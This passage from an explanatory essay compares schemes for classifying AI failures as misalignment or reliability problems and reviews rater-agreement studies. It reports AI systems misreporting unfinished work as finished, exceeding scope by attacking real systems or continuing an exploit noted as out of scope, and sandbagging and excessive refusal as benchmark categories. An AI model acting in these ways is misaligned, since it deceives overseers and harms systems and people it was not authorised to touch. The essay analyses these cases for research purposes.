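6. making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society

Anyone who treats one of these problems as the core one is assuming a theory about how it relates to the others, and calling them all "alignment" hides that assumption. Many mainstream researchers count progress on the third problem, task reliability, as alignment work. Researchers who worry about takeover often dismiss it as capabilities research labeled as safety. Grietzer thinks each side should say how it expects better reliability to affect the risk of takeover. That would be more productive than arguing about what counts as alignment.

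Grietzer also doubts that learning human values is the key to the rest. People can be kind to friends without knowing everything those friends care about, so good behaviour doesn't require knowing someone's values completely. Such knowledge isn't sufficient either, because a system can understand values without caring about them.

The list is more useful for classifying research programmes than for classifying failures. A coding agent that leaves a job half done has clearly fallen short on the third problem, but classifying the failure this way doesn't explain why the agent stopped.

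Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that misalignment can become an untestable "catch-all explanation" when people apply the term to particular cases. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so people can call almost any bad outcome unintended and then count it as evidence of misalignment. Drawing on negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time, Großmann proposes that investigators specify the intended behaviour before looking at the result. This would be a fairer way to judge the coding assistant that deleted files, but investigators would still have to explain why it departed from the intended behaviour.

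Another option is to name the behaviour and leave the cause open. *Alignment Forecasting* lists 16 failure modes with one-line descriptions. Hallucination is "confidently fabricates plausible information", and excessive refusal means turning down legitimate requests. Others include power-seeking, concealing uncertainty and taking risky actions without permission. The researchers measure each with 200 multiple-choice questions in which one option is the misaligned one. In one question, a student wants advice on a research paper and will judge the advice by how many relevant references it includes. The bad answer tells the student to fill the paper with references whether or not they are relevant. A grader can mark that answer without knowing why the model chose it. (A few labels do bring in motives. "Sandbagging" means performing badly on purpose.)

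The list of 16 behaviours is precise enough to support predictions. Before a model was trained on a set of examples, a forecasting system estimated whether the training would noticeably increase each behaviour. Given one case where the behaviour increased and one where it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability of an increase about 80% of the time. It relied almost entirely on one signal, the strongest push towards any of the 16 behaviours that it found in the data. The 16 behaviours may therefore have far fewer causes.

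Domingues and colleagues warn that behavioural scores can also rise because a model has lost abilities. This can affect their scores for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, which compare a model's answer with a reference answer. They flag a result when further training has lowered the model's capability score by more than five points.

Besides the behaviour itself, Guan and colleagues consider only whether the model could solve the problem. Repeated trials are enough to establish this, without any claim about what the model believed. In their scheme, an invented birthday is an answer to an unsolvable question. But that category doesn't show whether the model could tell that it couldn't answer the question, which is what the dispute over hallucination is mostly about.

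### Three schemes and five cases

None of the three main schemes was designed for all of the following cases, but their definitions can be applied to them.

| Case | Hubinger | Shah, Irpan and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone shoots a child for wearing a hat | Intent alignment failure | Misalignment, because the hat rule is in the drone | Reliability failure if the classifier is to blame, misalignment if the drone has a wrong goal |
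| The CoinRun agent ignores the coin | Intent alignment failure | Misalignment, if missing a coin counts as harm | Misalignment |
| DeepSeek-V3 invents a birthday | Depends on its behavioural objective | Probably misalignment, if training rewarded guessing | Reliability failure |
| Claude Opus 4.5 reports unfinished work as finished | Depends on its behavioural objective | Probably misalignment, if training rewarded apparent success | Reliability failure for the code, possibly misalignment for the report |
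| Claude Mythos 5 attacks real systems in a misconfigured test | Depends on its behavioural objective | Mistake if the false prompt explains the attack, misalignment if the model's own reasoning does | Misalignment, if the model tends to behave this way |

The schemes agree about the CoinRun agent and nearly agree about the drone. Their agreement about the CoinRun agent is unsurprising, because researchers built it to demonstrate a wrong goal and knew exactly what its training had rewarded.

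They conflict most clearly over the birthday example. The international report puts hallucination under reliability whatever its cause, while DeepMind's definition counts a habit of guessing as misalignment if training produced it. DeepMind's classifications also depend heavily on its special sense of "know". In the everyday sense, neither the drone nor the CoinRun agent knows what its developers intended, so both failures would instead count as mistakes.

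Classifying the drone and the CoinRun agent requires no facts about beliefs. Classifying the other three cases under Hubinger's scheme requires knowing what the model would do across many situations, including ones where it had the missing fact or knew its target was real. Anyone can run such tests on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Outsiders can test the two finished Claude models, but they can't inspect the models' internal activity or see what their training rewarded. Even Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' own accounts at first, and changed its verdict on the misconfigured tests after replaying them.

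An agent's written reasoning occasionally makes a failure easier to classify. Großmann quotes an agent from a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which METR, the independent evaluator, classed as misalignment. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and it continued. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about the scope. Mythos 5 left no such statement about the systems it attacked, because it had convinced itself that they were simulated.

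### Do people agree on causes?

A scheme is of little use if two people who apply it to the same failure reach different verdicts. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each rater flags 5% of cases as violations. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases by chance. If they agree on only 90%, they have never flagged the same case, and kappa is about −0.05.

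No published study appears to have asked raters to separate wrong goals from missing skills. In the nearest studies, raters sorted failures into other categories and agreed fairly well after practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports early agreement of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. In a later check, two human raters reached between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on what they labelled. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports 0.66 between two rounds of labelling. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts who sorted failures of medical AI teams averaged 0.76.

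Raters agree less when they have to judge what an agent was thinking, as most disputes about alignment require. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached an agreement score of 0.85, but only after five rounds. They found it easier to agree on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts a report, than on failures that required a judgement about the agent's thinking. The researchers treat their findings on the second kind as less certain.

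AI raters are less dependable. Two AI models that labelled failures in *BenchTrace* (2026) had kappas between 0.23 and 0.64 across six tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with humans about whether coding agents had read forbidden files (kappa 0.85), but its kappa was about zero for two rarer violations. The rarity of those violations partly explains the low kappas, as in the example with 5% of cases.

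An AI rater can also be consistent but wrong. Trinh and colleagues' AI judge had a kappa of 0.93, but this measured its agreement with itself on repeated runs. One of its labels applies when a model "knows it has bad output" and submits it anyway. The judge has to infer from a transcript what the model knew, and it could make the same mistake on every run. The team did review samples of its verdicts by hand.

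The most detailed study, *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), used maths problems in eleven languages to examine a failure in which a model notices an important detail and then drops or misuses it. An AI inspector and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were wrong (0.93) but hardly at all on whether this failure had occurred (0.09). Two native speakers who judged the same cases independently agreed much better (0.66, excluding cases the second speaker found unclear).

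The AI model had first worked from different instructions than the humans. When Beesetty gave it the humans' definition, example and question, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Vague or mismatched instructions had caused most of the disagreement, so better definitions could reduce it.

Precise definitions don't help if a failure fits several categories and the rater may choose only one. Half of the 1,546 failures in the study showed evidence of more than one category. The inspector's software checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Changing that order, with the same model answers, shifted the main category's share of failures between 26% and 76%. The unfinished code and its misleading report would cause the same problem in any scheme that allowed only one label for the whole episode.

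Beesetty also found that some failures came from the translations rather than the models. In one group of problems, the inspector reported dropped details about four times as often as the native speakers did. The Bengali and Chinese translations had left out a clause that the official answer depended on, so the models were solving a different problem from the one the inspector was marking.
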